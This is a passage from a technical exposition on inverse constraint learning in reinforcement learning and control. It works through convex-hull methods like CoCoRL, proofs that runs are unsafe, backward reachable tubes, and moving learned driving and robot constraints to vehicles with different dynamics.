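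The *feature expectations* of a policy are the expected totals of each feature over a run, with the same discounting. Lindner and colleagues assume that every cost is a weighted sum of the features, with weights the learner doesn't know. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same costs, even if they drive differently.

Suppose there are two features, minutes spent over the speed limit and minutes spent too close to the car in front. Ignoring discounting, a careful driver averages (0, 0) per trip, a fast driver (4, 1) and a close follower (1, 4). All three are safe, but the learner doesn't know how much of each budget they use.

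### Why every mixture is safe

A person could flip a coin before each trip and then drive like either the fast driver or the close follower. The feature expectations of this policy are (2.5, 2.5), halfway between the two. Its costs are also halfway between theirs, and the average of two numbers within a budget is within the budget too. For any share *w* between 0 and 1,

$$J_j(\text{mixture}) = w\,J_j(\pi_1) + (1-w)\,J_j(\pi_2) \le w\,b_j + (1-w)\,b_j = b_j.$$

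The same holds for any number of experts. The feature expectations of all possible mixtures form the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, which for the three drivers is a triangle. Any policy whose feature expectations lie in the triangle is safe, even if it drives in a way that none of the three did. The experts must be safe, but they don't need to be skilled for the argument to hold.

CoCoRL represents the hull as a list of linear inequalities. It treats each inequality as an inferred cost function with its own upper limit. A standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm then finds the best policy for a new reward within those limits.

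Lindner and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee the safety of a larger set without further assumptions. The true safety boundary could be the edge of the hull itself, which would make every policy outside it unsafe. The experts would all still be safe, and suitable rewards would make each of them optimal, so they could have produced the same demonstrations. Since the demonstrations can't rule this case out, a learner that must never choose an unsafe policy has to give up every safe policy outside the hull.

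The learner can forbid some surprising policies. If every recorded driver spends at least one minute over the speed limit, so does every mixture of their policies, and the learner forbids obeying the limit for a whole trip. A designer could permit such policies again by assuming that speeding never makes a trip safer. That assumption is easy to accept, but it doesn't come from the demonstrations.

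### How many demonstrations it takes

More demonstrations make the hull larger. To calculate how fast the loss shrinks, Lindner and colleagues assume that each expert is optimal, that rewards are also weighted sums of the features, and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. The true safe set is then a shape with flat sides, and for every reward, one of its corners is a best policy. The learner loses no task value on a new task if some expert has demonstrated the best corner for that task.

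If the true safe set has at most *f* corners, the probability of losing any task value on a new task is at most δ after

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\delta/f)}{\log(1-\delta/f)}$$

demonstrations. For δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,060 demonstrations with 10 corners and 15,200 with 100. The number of corners can itself grow quickly, typically on the order of *n* to the power *d*/2 for *n* constraints and *d* features. Ten constraints on eight features could produce something like 10,000 corners.

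The formula is quite pessimistic, though. A new task loses value only if its best corner is one that all *k* demonstrations missed. If a task's best policy is at corner *v* with probability *p*ᵥ, the probability of a loss is at most

$$\sum_v p_v\,(1-p_v)^k \;\le\; \frac{f}{e\,k},$$

where *e* is about 2.718. The left-hand sum is the starting point of Lindner and colleagues' own proof, and the bound on the right follows because no term of the sum can exceed 1/(*ek*). By this calculation, 74 demonstrations are enough for 10 corners and 736 for 100. The tasks that still lose value after that are mostly unusual ones, because a corner that many tasks need is unlikely to go unseen for long.

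In theory, approximately optimal experts are much harder to learn from. For noisy experts, whose probability of choosing a policy rises exponentially with its reward, Lindner and colleagues replace the denominator with log(1 − exp(−β*d*/(1 − γ))), where β measures how strongly the expert prefers higher reward. With β = 1, four features and γ = 0.9, the formula requires more than 10¹⁸ demonstrations. It shows that the loss eventually disappears but doesn't usefully estimate how many demonstrations that takes.

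The safety guarantee also weakens in practice, because the learner doesn't have the experts' policies and must estimate each expert's feature expectations from a limited number of recorded runs. A reckless driver who happened not to crash in those runs will look safe. With these estimates, the guarantee holds only up to some tolerance and with high probability, and halving the tolerance takes four times as many runs from each expert. A stricter learner could keep only the policies that stay inside the hull for every plausible value of the feature expectations. Lindner and colleagues warn that this set may be empty when the estimates are rough, in which case the learner would permit nothing.

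### Why a penalty cannot replace the budget

Adding a learned penalty to the reward and ignoring the budgets would be simpler, but the penalty can stop working when the other rewards change, as the two-path example showed. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some cases no penalty works even for the original task.

The counterexample has one state and two actions. Suppose a delivery van can take either of two streets, and the residents of each street accept at most half of the trips. The only safe policy is to choose randomly between the streets with equal probability, which is what the expert does. For this policy to be optimal, the learned reward must be the same for both streets. But then taking the first street every day is also optimal, even though it exceeds that street's limit. Maximizing the learned reward therefore does not favor the safe policy.

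A shared penalty fails for another reason when there are several tasks. If one task gives one point on either street, the penalties on the two streets must be equal. If another task gives no points on the first street and one point on the second, the penalty must be one point higher on the second street, so no single penalty works for both tasks.

Kim and colleagues point out that this second result doesn't apply to their constraint game, because the game scales the learned constraint differently for each task. In this example, a one-point penalty on the second street would work for both tasks if its weight were zero on the first task and one on the second.

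### Tests on a grid and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on a ten-by-ten grid with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. One action in five was random. CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and their reward approached that of the best safe policy as demonstrations were added. None of the penalty-based methods learned safe policies, not even one that was given the experts' true rewards.

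Lindner and colleagues also tested a learner that stored the experts' policies and chose the best one for each new reward. When the dynamics stayed the same, it did exactly as well as CoCoRL, even when the goals moved. The features in this test recorded how often the agent took each action in each cell, and the reward was a weighted sum of them, so the best point in the hull is always a corner, which is one of the demonstrations. Mixing experts creates more policies that are provably safe, but none of them gets a higher reward than the best expert.

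This supports Kim and colleagues' objection that a learner restricted to mixtures of the experts' policies can only replay what the experts did, so it can't generalize usefully and may do very badly on a new task. On the grid, the hull had an advantage only when the dynamics changed. When Lindner and colleagues removed the random actions, the remembered policies became unsafe, while CoCoRL computed a new policy within the learned budgets and stayed safe.

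The driving test answers the objection better. A simulated car had to cross a four-way intersection. It could be over the speed limit in at most 20% of the steps, too close to another car in 20%, off the road in 10% and in a collision in 5%, so a policy that counts as safe here may still crash occasionally. The demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and CoCoRL then had to drive straight ahead. With enough demonstrations, it did so safely and earned a good reward, while the learner that stored the experts' policies could only turn.

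CoCoRL could drive straight because Lindner and colleagues gave the constraint learner only four features, one for each kind of bad event. A car going straight can have the same rates of speeding and close following as a car that turns, so it can lie inside the hull. The full list of nine features included one for having reached the goal straight ahead. That feature is zero in every left or right turn, and therefore in every mixture of them, so a hull built from all nine features would have excluded driving straight. Lindner and colleagues say their method also works with the full list but needs more varied demonstrations to learn that the other features are harmless. CoCoRL thus generalized because people already knew that the direction of travel doesn't affect these limits.

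CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. With fewer, the hull was often so small that the search program found no policy inside it. The system then fell back on a controller that stopped the car before the intersection and kept it there, which is safe but earns no reward. Some of this loss came from the search program, which relied heavily on random guesses to find its first permitted policy. A better program might have found policies that this one missed. Every policy the program found inside the hull was safe, even when Lindner and colleagues collected the demonstrations among defensive drivers and then tested the car among aggressive ones.

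The penalty-based methods earned decent rewards and usually avoided crashes, since a crash also lowers the reward. But they broke the speed limit and drove too close to other cars when doing so increased the reward, and they did this more often on a new task. Lindner and colleagues suspect that the learned penalty was no longer the right size for that task.

### Runs that the expert must have rejected

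The opposite default is to permit everything the learner can't prove unsafe. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* gives a method for these proofs. It assumes the expert is efficient, so any feasible run more efficient than the expert's must break the constraint somewhere. A run is feasible if it has the same start and goal as the expert's and obeys the vehicle's dynamics and control limits.

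Chou, Berenson and Ozay find these rejected runs with a technique called hit-and-run sampling:

1. Start with the expert's own run.
2. Pick a random direction in which to change the whole run.
3. Move a random distance in that direction, without leaving the set of feasible runs that are cheaper than the expert's.
4. Repeat from the new run.

After many repetitions, the samples are spread evenly over all the runs that score better than the demonstration on the task's objective. The learner then divides the space into cells, each to be labelled safe or unsafe. Every cell on a demonstration must be labelled safe, and every rejected run must include at least one cell labelled unsafe. To test a particular cell, the learner labels it safe and checks whether any labelling of the other cells still meets these requirements. If none does, the cell is provably unsafe.

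*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) explains that the labels on a grid are independent, so learning about one cell never shows that another is safe. A cell can therefore be proved safe only if a demonstration visits it, and a learner that permitted only proven cells would again forbid everything the expert did not do.

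The proofs of danger depend on the assumption that the expert is efficient. The careful drivers at the wall, for example, would make the faster stop look forbidden, as the bus driver did. If the experts' maximum inefficiency is known, the learner can correct for it by counting as dangerous only runs that are faster than the expert's by more than that margin. The careful drivers take about 45% longer than necessary, so only runs of less than 6.875 seconds would count, and those do end in a crash. However, a wide margin leaves fewer rejected runs to learn from.

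Chou, Berenson and Ozay studied this problem with human drivers in a simulator, who had to steer around a box and between trees. They treated any run whose cost was at least 10% lower than the human's as certainly unsafe, and runs closer in cost as unsafe with a lower probability. The learned map had the largest error in all their experiments. Newer systems still use the same basic argument. For example, *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for controlling robots through language, simulates random inputs and treats those with a lower cost than the demonstration as violations of the constraint.

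### Four demonstrations on a five-by-five grid

A small example shows how much the rejected runs add. An agent moves between neighboring cells of a five-by-five grid, including diagonally, and takes the shortest path that avoids a U-shaped unsafe region. Each of the 25 cells can be safe or unsafe, so there are 2²⁵ possible constraints, or about 34 million. Chou, Berenson and Ozay counted how many were still consistent with the evidence after each of four demonstrations.

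| Demonstrations | Cells visited | Constraints left, using visits only | Constraints left, using rejected runs too | Safe cells not yet visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 262,144 | 11,648 | 59% |
| 2 | 13 | 4,096 | 48 | 24% |
| 3 | 15 | 1,024 | 12 | 12% |
| 4 | 17 | 256 | 3 | 0% |

Each newly visited cell halves the number of possible constraints, so the number of visited cells can be calculated from how many constraints are still possible. After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 possible constraints. The rejected runs prove that six of these cells are unsafe and that at least one of the other two is too. This leaves three possible constraints, which forbid the first of those two cells, the second, or both, in addition to the six.

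More demonstrations would not prove either of the two cells unsafe, because every more efficient run that passes through one also passes through the other or through a cell already known to be unsafe. Both are unsafe, so a learner that permits whatever it can't prove unsafe would allow 19 cells, two of them wrongly, an overreach of 10.5%.

Forbidding every unvisited cell gives the right answer here because the four demonstrations happen to visit all 17 safe cells. After one demonstration, this rule would have wrongly forbidden 59% of them, as the last column shows. The grid is small enough for four paths to cover its safe cells, which is rarely possible in a larger space.

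Some rejected runs are much more informative than others. If a run passes through five cells of unknown status, rejecting it rules out only one of the 32 possible combinations, the one in which all five are safe. Rejecting a run with a single unknown cell shows that the cell is unsafe, which rules out half of the possible constraints. Chou, Berenson and Ozay therefore hold most of a demonstration fixed and vary only a short stretch of it, so that only a few cells could make the new run unsafe.

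### Only a thin shell can be proved unsafe

Rejected runs can prove that a state is unsafe only near the edge of the unsafe region. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* proves that any state a learner can identify as unsafe with certainty lies within Δ*x* of the region's boundary, where Δ*x* is the greatest distance the system can move in one step.

A rejected run shows only that at least one of its states is unsafe. To prove that a particular state is unsafe, the learner must know that all the others in the run are safe, including those immediately before and after it. Any state it can prove unsafe is therefore at most one step inside the unsafe region. In continuous time, the steps become infinitely short, and the provable part of the region shrinks to its boundary.

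Suppose the unsafe region is a round pond 100 metres across and a walking robot covers at most one metre per step. Demonstrations of people walking around the pond can prove at most a one-metre band along the shore unsafe, which is about 4% of the pond's area, so a learner that permits everything not proven unsafe would permit the other 96%.

On its own, this overreach might do little harm. A robot that starts on the bank and moves at most one metre at a time can't step over a band one metre wide. If the band has no gaps, the robot can't reach the permitted water in the middle without breaking a proven prohibition.

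In practice, the band usually has gaps. By the theorem, all provably unsafe states lie in the shell, but many states in the shell can't be proved unsafe. When the expert minimizes path length, a straight stretch of a demonstration can't be shortened, so it yields no rejected runs. For this reason, Chou, Berenson and Ozay couldn't prove states unsafe along the long straight edges of an unsafe region. Restrictive dynamics also make gaps, because a vehicle with only one feasible way to reach its goal has no alternatives that are better by the expert's objective. Across their experiments, the provably unsafe set tended to be much smaller than the true one.

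If a new task puts the pond between a robot and its goal, the shortest permitted route goes through such a gap and straight across the water. The band also protects only robots that move no faster than the one it was learned for. A robot that covers three metres in a step could jump over it.

Some supposed proofs that a cell is unsafe can also be wrong, which leads the learner to prohibit safe behavior. A computer checks a continuous run only at certain moments. If the run crosses the unsafe region between two of them, the learner may mark a safe cell elsewhere on the route as unsafe. In an experiment with a simulated car, this produced a cluster of falsely prohibited cells next to the real unsafe region. A later demonstration that passes through one of these cells corrects the mistake, because the learner then discards the rejected run that caused it.

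Chou, Berenson and Ozay filled in the interior by assuming that neighboring cells tend to have the same status, and recovered one U-shaped region without error. But the assumption is not guaranteed to hold, and it could also fill in a safe passage that no demonstrator used.

A well-chosen feature can also help. In another experiment, a robot had to avoid slopes steeper than 0.05 and had access to the slope at every point of the terrain. A single demonstration was enough to recover the limit exactly. As at the intersection, the learner could generalize because someone had specified which property mattered.

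### The region that neither method can decide

The example of the three drivers can show what remains unproven after both kinds of proof are applied. Suppose now that each driver is safe and also earns as much as the rules allow of some reward that the learner doesn't know. The triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 4) is still provably safe.

A policy with six minutes of speeding and one minute of close following, (6, 1), is provably unsafe. The fast driver could have driven like either of the others, so (4, 1) must be at least as good as both (0, 0) and (1, 4) by that driver's reward. Going from (4, 1) to (6, 1) means moving further away from both alternatives:

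$$(6,1) - (4,1) = 0.4\,\big[(4,1)-(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{2}{15}\,\big[(4,1)-(1,4)\big].$$

As long as the fast driver isn't indifferent between all three policies, (6, 1) would have earned more than (4, 1). The fast driver did not choose (6, 1), so that policy must be against the rules. Lindner and colleagues use this construction to divide all policies into provably safe, provably unsafe and undecided ones.

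The policy (4, 4) is among the undecided ones. It is unsafe if the true rule allows at most five minutes of speeding and close following combined, but safe if the rule allows up to four minutes of each. All three drivers obey both rules, and under either rule each of them could be optimal for some reward. Demonstrations like these don't reveal whether the two risks add up, because no driver took much of both.

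A better algorithm can't close this gap. Lindner and colleagues prove that, if the learner knows nothing about the rewards, the set of policies their method proves unsafe is also as large as possible. The demonstrations are consistent with each remaining policy being either safe or unsafe. Knowing the rewards may settle some of these cases, as the rejected runs do on the five-by-five grid, but even there two cells remained undecided.

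The size of the undecided region depends on what else the learner knows and which demonstrations it gets. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) shrinks the undecided region by assuming that the unsafe region is made of simple shapes, such as boxes. In its comparison on a U-shaped region, the earlier grid method mislabeled nothing but left much of the space undecided. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) instead chooses new starting points and goals for which the expert's best route is likely to touch the unknown region.

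For the cases that remain, a designer can also choose a default between the two extremes. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes a method that scores each action by combining its expected reward with an estimate of how safe the states are. Its stated aim is to balance staying conservative with making high-reward runs more likely, even if some steps in those runs may be unsafe. Such a learner can recover some of the safe behavior that the hull forbids, but it lacks the hull's guarantee against overreach. Whether it allows a policy like (4, 4) depends on how much weight its designers give to reward, since both possible rules fit the demonstrations equally well.

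## Why learned constraints mark where failure has become unavoidable

Demonstrations leave another ambiguity, which unlimited data would not remove. Safe drivers avoid both the failure set and the surrounding states from which failure is unavoidable, so their recordings can't show which of the two they were trying to avoid. Qadri and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions a learner recovers the whole backward reachable tube, which includes both, rather than the failure set alone.

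### Two rules that lead to the same driving

Suppose one expert must never enter the failure set *F* and another must never enter the tube. Both maximize the same measure of performance, *P*:

$$\max_{\pi} P(\pi) \ \text{ with } \pi \text{ never in } F, \qquad\qquad \max_{\pi} P(\pi) \ \text{ with } \pi \text{ never in } \mathrm{BRT}(F).$$

Qadri and colleagues prove in a lemma that these problems have the same solutions. The tube contains the failure set, so a policy that avoids the tube also avoids failure. A policy that enters the tube will fail whatever it does next, so a policy that avoids failure must also avoid the tube. The two constraints therefore allow the same policies, and for any *P*, both problems have the same best policy.

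A driver who thinks only about avoiding the wall and a driver who has memorized the stopping distance for every speed therefore produce the same recordings. The lemma also means that banning states where failure is unavoidable doesn't reduce the reward a safe policy can earn, since no safe policy could enter them. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, likewise dispute the common belief that overriding unsafe actions with a filter must reduce performance.

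When there are disturbances, the tube includes every state from which the *worst* disturbance leads to failure. On the damp road, a car at 30 metres per second needs 75 metres to be sure of stopping. A driver who brakes only at 60 metres but gets good grip by luck will still stop in time, so the recording will show a safe run through the tube. The lemma therefore holds only if the expert would be safe in all conditions, including those that did not occur during the recording. Recordings must also be long enough, since one that ends two seconds before a crash looks safe.

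### What an ideal learner recovers

The lemma shows that demonstrations cannot separate the tube from the failure set, but it doesn't say what a learner will make of them. For that, Qadri and colleagues analyze one round of the constraint game with a perfect solver. Their expert maximizes reward plus a bonus for entropy, or randomness, so it tries every permitted course of action at least occasionally. The round has three steps:

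1. Train a policy with the same reward and the same entropy bonus, but with nothing forbidden.
2. Compare how often each state *s* occurs under the learner's policy, ρ_L(*s*), and under the expert's, ρ_E(*s*).
3. Fit a classifier that gives high scores to the learner's states and low scores to the expert's.

If the classifier can take any form, the best one is

$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

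The learner has no prohibitions and a taste for randomness, so it visits every state and the numerator is always positive. Inside the tube, the denominator is zero, because a safe expert never goes there, and the score is infinite. Outside the tube, nothing keeps the expert away and the entropy bonus eventually takes it everywhere, so the score is finite. If the learner forbids exactly the states with an infinite score, the forbidden set is the tube and the learned allowed set is the viability kernel:

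$$\{\, s : \text{score}(s) = \infty \,\} = \mathrm{BRT}(F), \qquad A = K.$$

Lost safe behavior, overreach, and the loss in task value for every possible reward are then all zero. In the single-task version of the constraint game, a learner that tried routes at random ended up forbidding everything the expert did not do. That does not happen here because the expert acts just as randomly. The expert will eventually brake at the last possible moment, which the careful drivers never did.

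### When the expert leaves viable states unvisited

The theorem depends on the expert visiting every viable state, which Qadri and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to guarantee in practice. They suggest using many tasks and adding up the experts' visits:

$$\rho_E(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_{E,k}(s),$$

where *K* is here the number of tasks and ρ with the subscripts *E*, *k* gives the visits of the expert on task *k*. One visit by one expert is enough to make the score finite. The proof otherwise stays the same, provided that all tasks share the same states, dynamics and constraint.

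More tasks help only if they take the experts to new states. If every driver on every task brakes gently, none of them enters the strip where the learner lost 23.8% of the kernel. The score there is infinite, as it is in states where failure is unavoidable, because the formula does not account for why the expert stayed away.

Real learners also have to use a finite cut-off instead of requiring an infinite score, so they forbid some states that the expert does visit, but rarely. Suppose a safe state accounts for 2% of the learner's steps and 0.01% of the expert's. Its score is log(0.02/0.0001) = 5.3. A cut-off of 3 would forbid it, along with every other state that the expert visits less than about a twentieth as often as the learner does. Raising the cut-off doesn't fully solve the problem, because the learner has to estimate the rates from recordings. In 10,000 recorded steps, the expert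 would be in that state once on average. If the steps were independent, there would be a 37% chance that the recordings included no visits to it, which would make its estimated score infinite.

States with little room for error are especially likely to get high scores, even with the theorem's ideal expert. Suppose every run earns the same reward, and at a fork one branch leads into open space while the other runs along the edge of the kernel. In the open, both available actions are safe at each of the next five steps, which gives 2⁵ = 32 safe continuations. At the edge, only one action is safe at each step, so there is only one safe continuation. An expert who maximizes entropy makes all safe runs equally likely and so takes the edge branch once in 33 runs. The learner, with nothing forbidden, takes it half the time. The edge branch then has a score of 2.8, and any cut-off below that forbids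 it. The hurried car's fastest safe stop runs along such an edge, so forbidding those states would rule out that stop.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* measures the effect of demonstrations that cover only part of the safe space. The method learns a constraint and then uses it to train a safety filter, which changes a controller's actions as little as possible while keeping the system out of forbidden states. In the simplest test, a robot had to cross a square with a round obstacle in the middle. The robot could stop instantly, so the tube of states from which failure was unavoidable was no larger than the obstacle. All 150 demonstrations passed near the center, and the learned constraint excluded both the obstacle and safe space farther out, where the expert had little reason to go.

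With this constraint, the robot reached its goal in 80.6% of runs, compared with 86.2% when the same training data had true safety labels. It never collided in either case. A competing method, which treats states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, also avoided every collision but reached the goal in only 9.8% of runs. On a harder task with a simulated quadrotor, success fell from 98.0% with true labels to 77.2% with the learned constraint, and collisions rose from 1.5% to 17.1%.

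The results were highly sensitive to the cut-off applied to the network's output, which was trained to be 1 for the learner's states and −1 for the expert's. The best cut-off ranged from 0.3 for an inverted pendulum to 0.6 for the robot and the quadrotor. The paper recommends trying several values on validation data, but this requires some way to recognize failures in the validation runs, and the method is meant for cases where nobody can specify the failure set.

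### A simulated car with strong and weak controls

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on a car that has to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The state consists of the car's position (*x*, *y*) and its heading θ. With dots for rates of change, the dynamics are

$$\dot x = (0.6 + v)\cos\theta + d_x, \qquad \dot y = (0.6 + v)\sin\theta + d_y, \qquad \dot\theta = \omega.$$

The car moves forward at 0.6 by default. Its controls are the extra speed *v* and the turning rate ω, and a disturbance such as wind pushes it by up to 0.6 in each coordinate. Both *v* and ω can range from −1.5 to 1.5 in the agile version and from −0.7 to 0.7 in the less agile one.

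The agile car can reverse at 0.9, which is faster than the strongest diagonal gust of 0.85, so it can always back away from an obstacle straight ahead. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1. With the wind behind it, it has to turn away instead, and it can't do that from close range, so its tube extends well beyond the obstacle for some headings. The agile car's tube extends only slightly beyond the obstacle, where a gust from the side can still push the car in.

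For each car, Qadri and colleagues trained experts that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. They ran the constraint game on the demonstrations alone. For the ground truth, they divided the three-dimensional state space into a grid of 200 × 200 × 200, or eight million points. At each point, a solver computed how close the car would come to the obstacle if it steered as well as possible against the worst disturbance. The tube consists of the states where this value is negative, meaning the car ends up inside the obstacle.

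The learned constraints looked similar to the computed tubes, and the constraint for the less agile car was larger, as the theorem predicts. The network could output only values from −1 to 1, and the maps mark states scoring above 0.6 as forbidden, so the experiment used a finite cut-off instead of the theorem's infinite score.

It is hard to tell how close the match was, because the paper shows accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall) only as bars in a chart, averaged over three training runs, with no figures in the text. The caption also describes the comparison as being with the true failure set. If that is literally true, the chart counts the less agile car's constraint as wrong when it correctly forbids a doomed state outside the obstacle.

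Even exact values for precision, the share of forbidden states that are unsafe, would not be enough to calculate the lost safe behavior, because the loss also depends on how much of the map the tube fills. Suppose the tube fills 10% of the map and the learner forbids all of it, with a precision of 80%. The forbidden set then covers 12.5% of the map, including 2.5% that is safe, so the loss is 2.5/90, or 2.8% of the kernel. If the tube filled half the map, the same precision would mean losing 25% of the kernel.

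Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to limited coverage. Using many more than 200 tasks was impractical because the game trains a complete policy for each one. They also explain that researchers had often assumed these methods recover the failure set itself because most earlier experiments used agile systems, for which the tube and the failure set are nearly the same.

### Moving a constraint to another vehicle

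Giving a car new brakes changes the tube, the set of states from which hitting the wall is unavoidable, even though the wall hasn't moved. Qadri and colleagues compare learning the tube instead of the wall to learning a value function instead of a reward function. A value function already accounts for the consequences of each state, which makes a good policy easier to find but makes the value function harder to reuse on a different system.

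Suppose an ideal learner watches experts in a car that can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared. It correctly learns that *d* must be at least *v*²/6. If an engineer then installs this constraint in a car that can brake at 8, that car loses 23.8% of its kernel. The loss is the same as for the careful drivers, but here the experts used all the braking their car had and the learner made no mistake, so more demonstrations from the old car would not help. The constraint may even forbid the state the new car starts in. At 100 metres and 30 metres per second the new car is safe, but the constraint requires 150 metres. Qadri and colleagues note that a transferred constraint can leave no policy that satisfies it.

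In the opposite direction, the weakly braked car receives the constraint *d* ≥ *v*²/16. The constraint now has an overreach of 23.8%, because it permits the same strip of states, which are doomed for this car. Whether this is dangerous depends on how the car uses the constraint. Qadri and colleagues warned in an early version of their paper that a less agile robot would probably enter unsafe regions while it learned. In the revised version, they point out that, by the lemma, the best policy under an agile system's constraint is about the same as under the robot's own. Both can be true, because the lemma describes the policy a perfect planner arrives at, while a robot that learns by trial and error may discover the doomed states by crashing.

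The outcome depends on how far the car looks ahead. The table shows the weakly braked car approaching the wall from 150 metres away at 30 metres per second. The car holds its speed as long as it can still find a plan that obeys the transferred constraint for the whole look-ahead, and then brakes as hard as it can.

| Look-ahead | Braking starts at | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| None, checks only the present state | 56 m | 23.7 m/s |
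| 2 seconds | 90 m | 19.0 m/s |
| 5 seconds | 127 m | 11.9 m/s |
| 10 seconds | 150 m | 0 m/s |

This car needs ten seconds to stop. A planner that looks ten seconds ahead with an accurate model of the car's brakes computes the missing part of the tube, but a filter that checks only the current state relies entirely on the stored set, which was computed for different brakes.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) draws a similar distinction between filters that check one step ahead against a stored safe set and predictive filters, which plan a short trajectory and don't need a large safe set. Requiring a short plan to end with the car at rest can make it safe, but it also makes the filter too cautious again. With a two-second plan, the weakly braked car could never go faster than 6 metres per second.

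Qadri and colleagues make a further claim about moving a constraint from a *moderately* agile system to a less agile one. They argue that the robot will avoid states from which it could have remained safe, and so perform worse than it would under its own tube. This does not follow from their assumptions. Let *b* be the old system and *a* the new one, and write *g*ₐ(*X*) for the states from which system *a* can't avoid entering a set *X*. Qadri and colleagues assume that the less agile system has the larger tube, so

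$$F \subseteq \mathrm{BRT}_b \subseteq \mathrm{BRT}_a.$$

Avoiding a larger set can only be harder, which gives

$$\mathrm{BRT}_a = g_a(F) \subseteq g_a(\mathrm{BRT}_b) \subseteq g_a(\mathrm{BRT}_a) = \mathrm{BRT}_a.$$

The last equality holds because a system outside its own tube can stay outside it forever, so the middle term must equal BRTₐ. As the paper states, *g*ₐ(BRT_b) contains BRTₐ, but under the paper's assumption the two sets are identical and no safe behavior is lost. In the braking example, a trajectory that stays viable with weak brakes never comes closer than *v*²/6, so it never reaches the limit of *v*²/16.

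The claim can be true if neither vehicle is better in every respect. For example, the old car might brake hard but barely steer, while the new one brakes weakly but can swerve. At 30 metres per second and 50 metres from a tree, the old car can't avoid hitting it, but the new one may be able to. If it can, the old tube isn't contained in the new one, and the transferred constraint forbids states that are safe for the new car.

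### Which guarantees survive a transfer

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied transfers in which both the reward and the dynamics change. They compared learning a separate constraint with learning a correction to the reward that makes the expert's behavior optimal. The correction takes less data, with an upper bound on the number of samples that is lower by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or about 11 when the discount factor γ is 0.7. But like the penalty on the two paths, the correction can stop working when the rewards change, and Yue and colleagues show that a change in the dynamics can also offset it.

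A separate constraint is more robust if it is hard, meaning that its budget is zero. Yue and colleagues prove that a hard constraint still blocks every violating action in both environments. As in the earlier methods, an untried action counts as a violation if it would have earned more than the expert's behavior.

The guarantee therefore covers only violations in both sets. It doesn't cover the strip between *v*²/16 and *v*²/6 for the weakly braked car, because that strip is dangerous only after the transfer. It also doesn't cover actions that were unsafe but offered no advantage in the old environment, such as the banned diagonal move that Scobee and Sastry's search missed.

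In Yue and colleagues' analysis of this formulation, an untried action that would earn no more reward than the expert's behavior can't have a higher expected cost than that behavior. Qadri and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, forbids the states such actions lead to if the learner visits them and the expert doesn't. Yue and colleagues' learner therefore loses less safe behavior, but it is more likely to act unsafely if a new reward makes an unsafe action attractive.

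With a positive budget, even the overlap is no longer protected. Ignoring discounting, suppose an agent is allowed an expected cost of at most 0.8 and the shortest path has a true cost of 1. A learned cost of 0.85 also puts that path over the budget, so it explains the expert's detour. In a new environment, the agent slips off the path 10% of the time before reaching the costly cell. The true expected cost falls to 0.9, which is still over the budget, but the learned cost falls to 0.765, which is under it, so the agent takes the path.

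Safety after a transfer doesn't guarantee a good policy. To bound the loss, Yue and colleagues assume that the true constraint is the same in both environments and that every policy visits every permitted state at some minimum rate, μ_min. The assumption holds if runs can start anywhere, but fails if a car always starts in the same place and can stay parked. Their proof then gives

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{1}{2\eta}\left(d_1 \sin\theta + \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\sigma}}\right)^{2}.$$

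The loss measures how far from optimal the truly best policy appears when scored with the learned constraint and an entropy bonus. The angle θ measures how much the dynamics have changed, *d*₁ is the error in the learned constraint, and ε₁ is the loss from the new reward under the old dynamics. Coverage affects the bound through η and σ, which are both proportional to the minimum visiting rate, μ_min. Halving μ_min makes the bound two to four times as large, so poor coverage weakens this guarantee too.

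The experiments used four seven-by-seven grid worlds. Between the old and new environments, the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%, and the reward at the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. The learned constraints remained safe and let the agent earn as much reward as the expert, while the reward corrections led to violations. In a test with a positive budget, the correction became unsafe once the reward at the goal had risen by 60%, but the learned constraint stayed safe when that reward doubled. Separate constraints also transferred better on HalfCheetah, where Yue and colleagues increased the reward by 10% and added noise to the robot's observations. These tests are better evidence about transfer to new rewards than to new vehicles, because none of them reduced what the agent could do, as weaker brakes would.

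*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the related problem of inferring the *reward* of an expert who obeys constraints. It shows that the inferred reward generalizes to new dynamics and new constraints only if it matches the true reward exactly, apart from an added constant.

### Recovering the obstacle itself

A learner that recovered the failure set could compute the right tube for any vehicle. One way to get closer to the failure set is to restrict what the constraint can depend on. In the forest, a constraint on position alone can't forbid approaching a tree too fast. If slow drivers have been everywhere between the trees, the learner has to permit all of that space, and only the trees remain forbidden. Qadri and colleagues suggest using features that don't depend on the dynamics, as long as the new system can match the expert's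 behavior on those features. This would not work for the wall, where failure depends on speed. Drivers come to rest at the wall, so a constraint on distance alone would have to permit being there at any speed.

Another possibility is to model how the expert turns a constraint into actions, then work backwards from the actions to the constraint. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that share a space and run safety filters. One robot watches another's filtered actions and uses the known structure of the filter to infer the constraint behind them. The paper specifies the conditions the method requires and reports tests in simulation and on four-legged robots.

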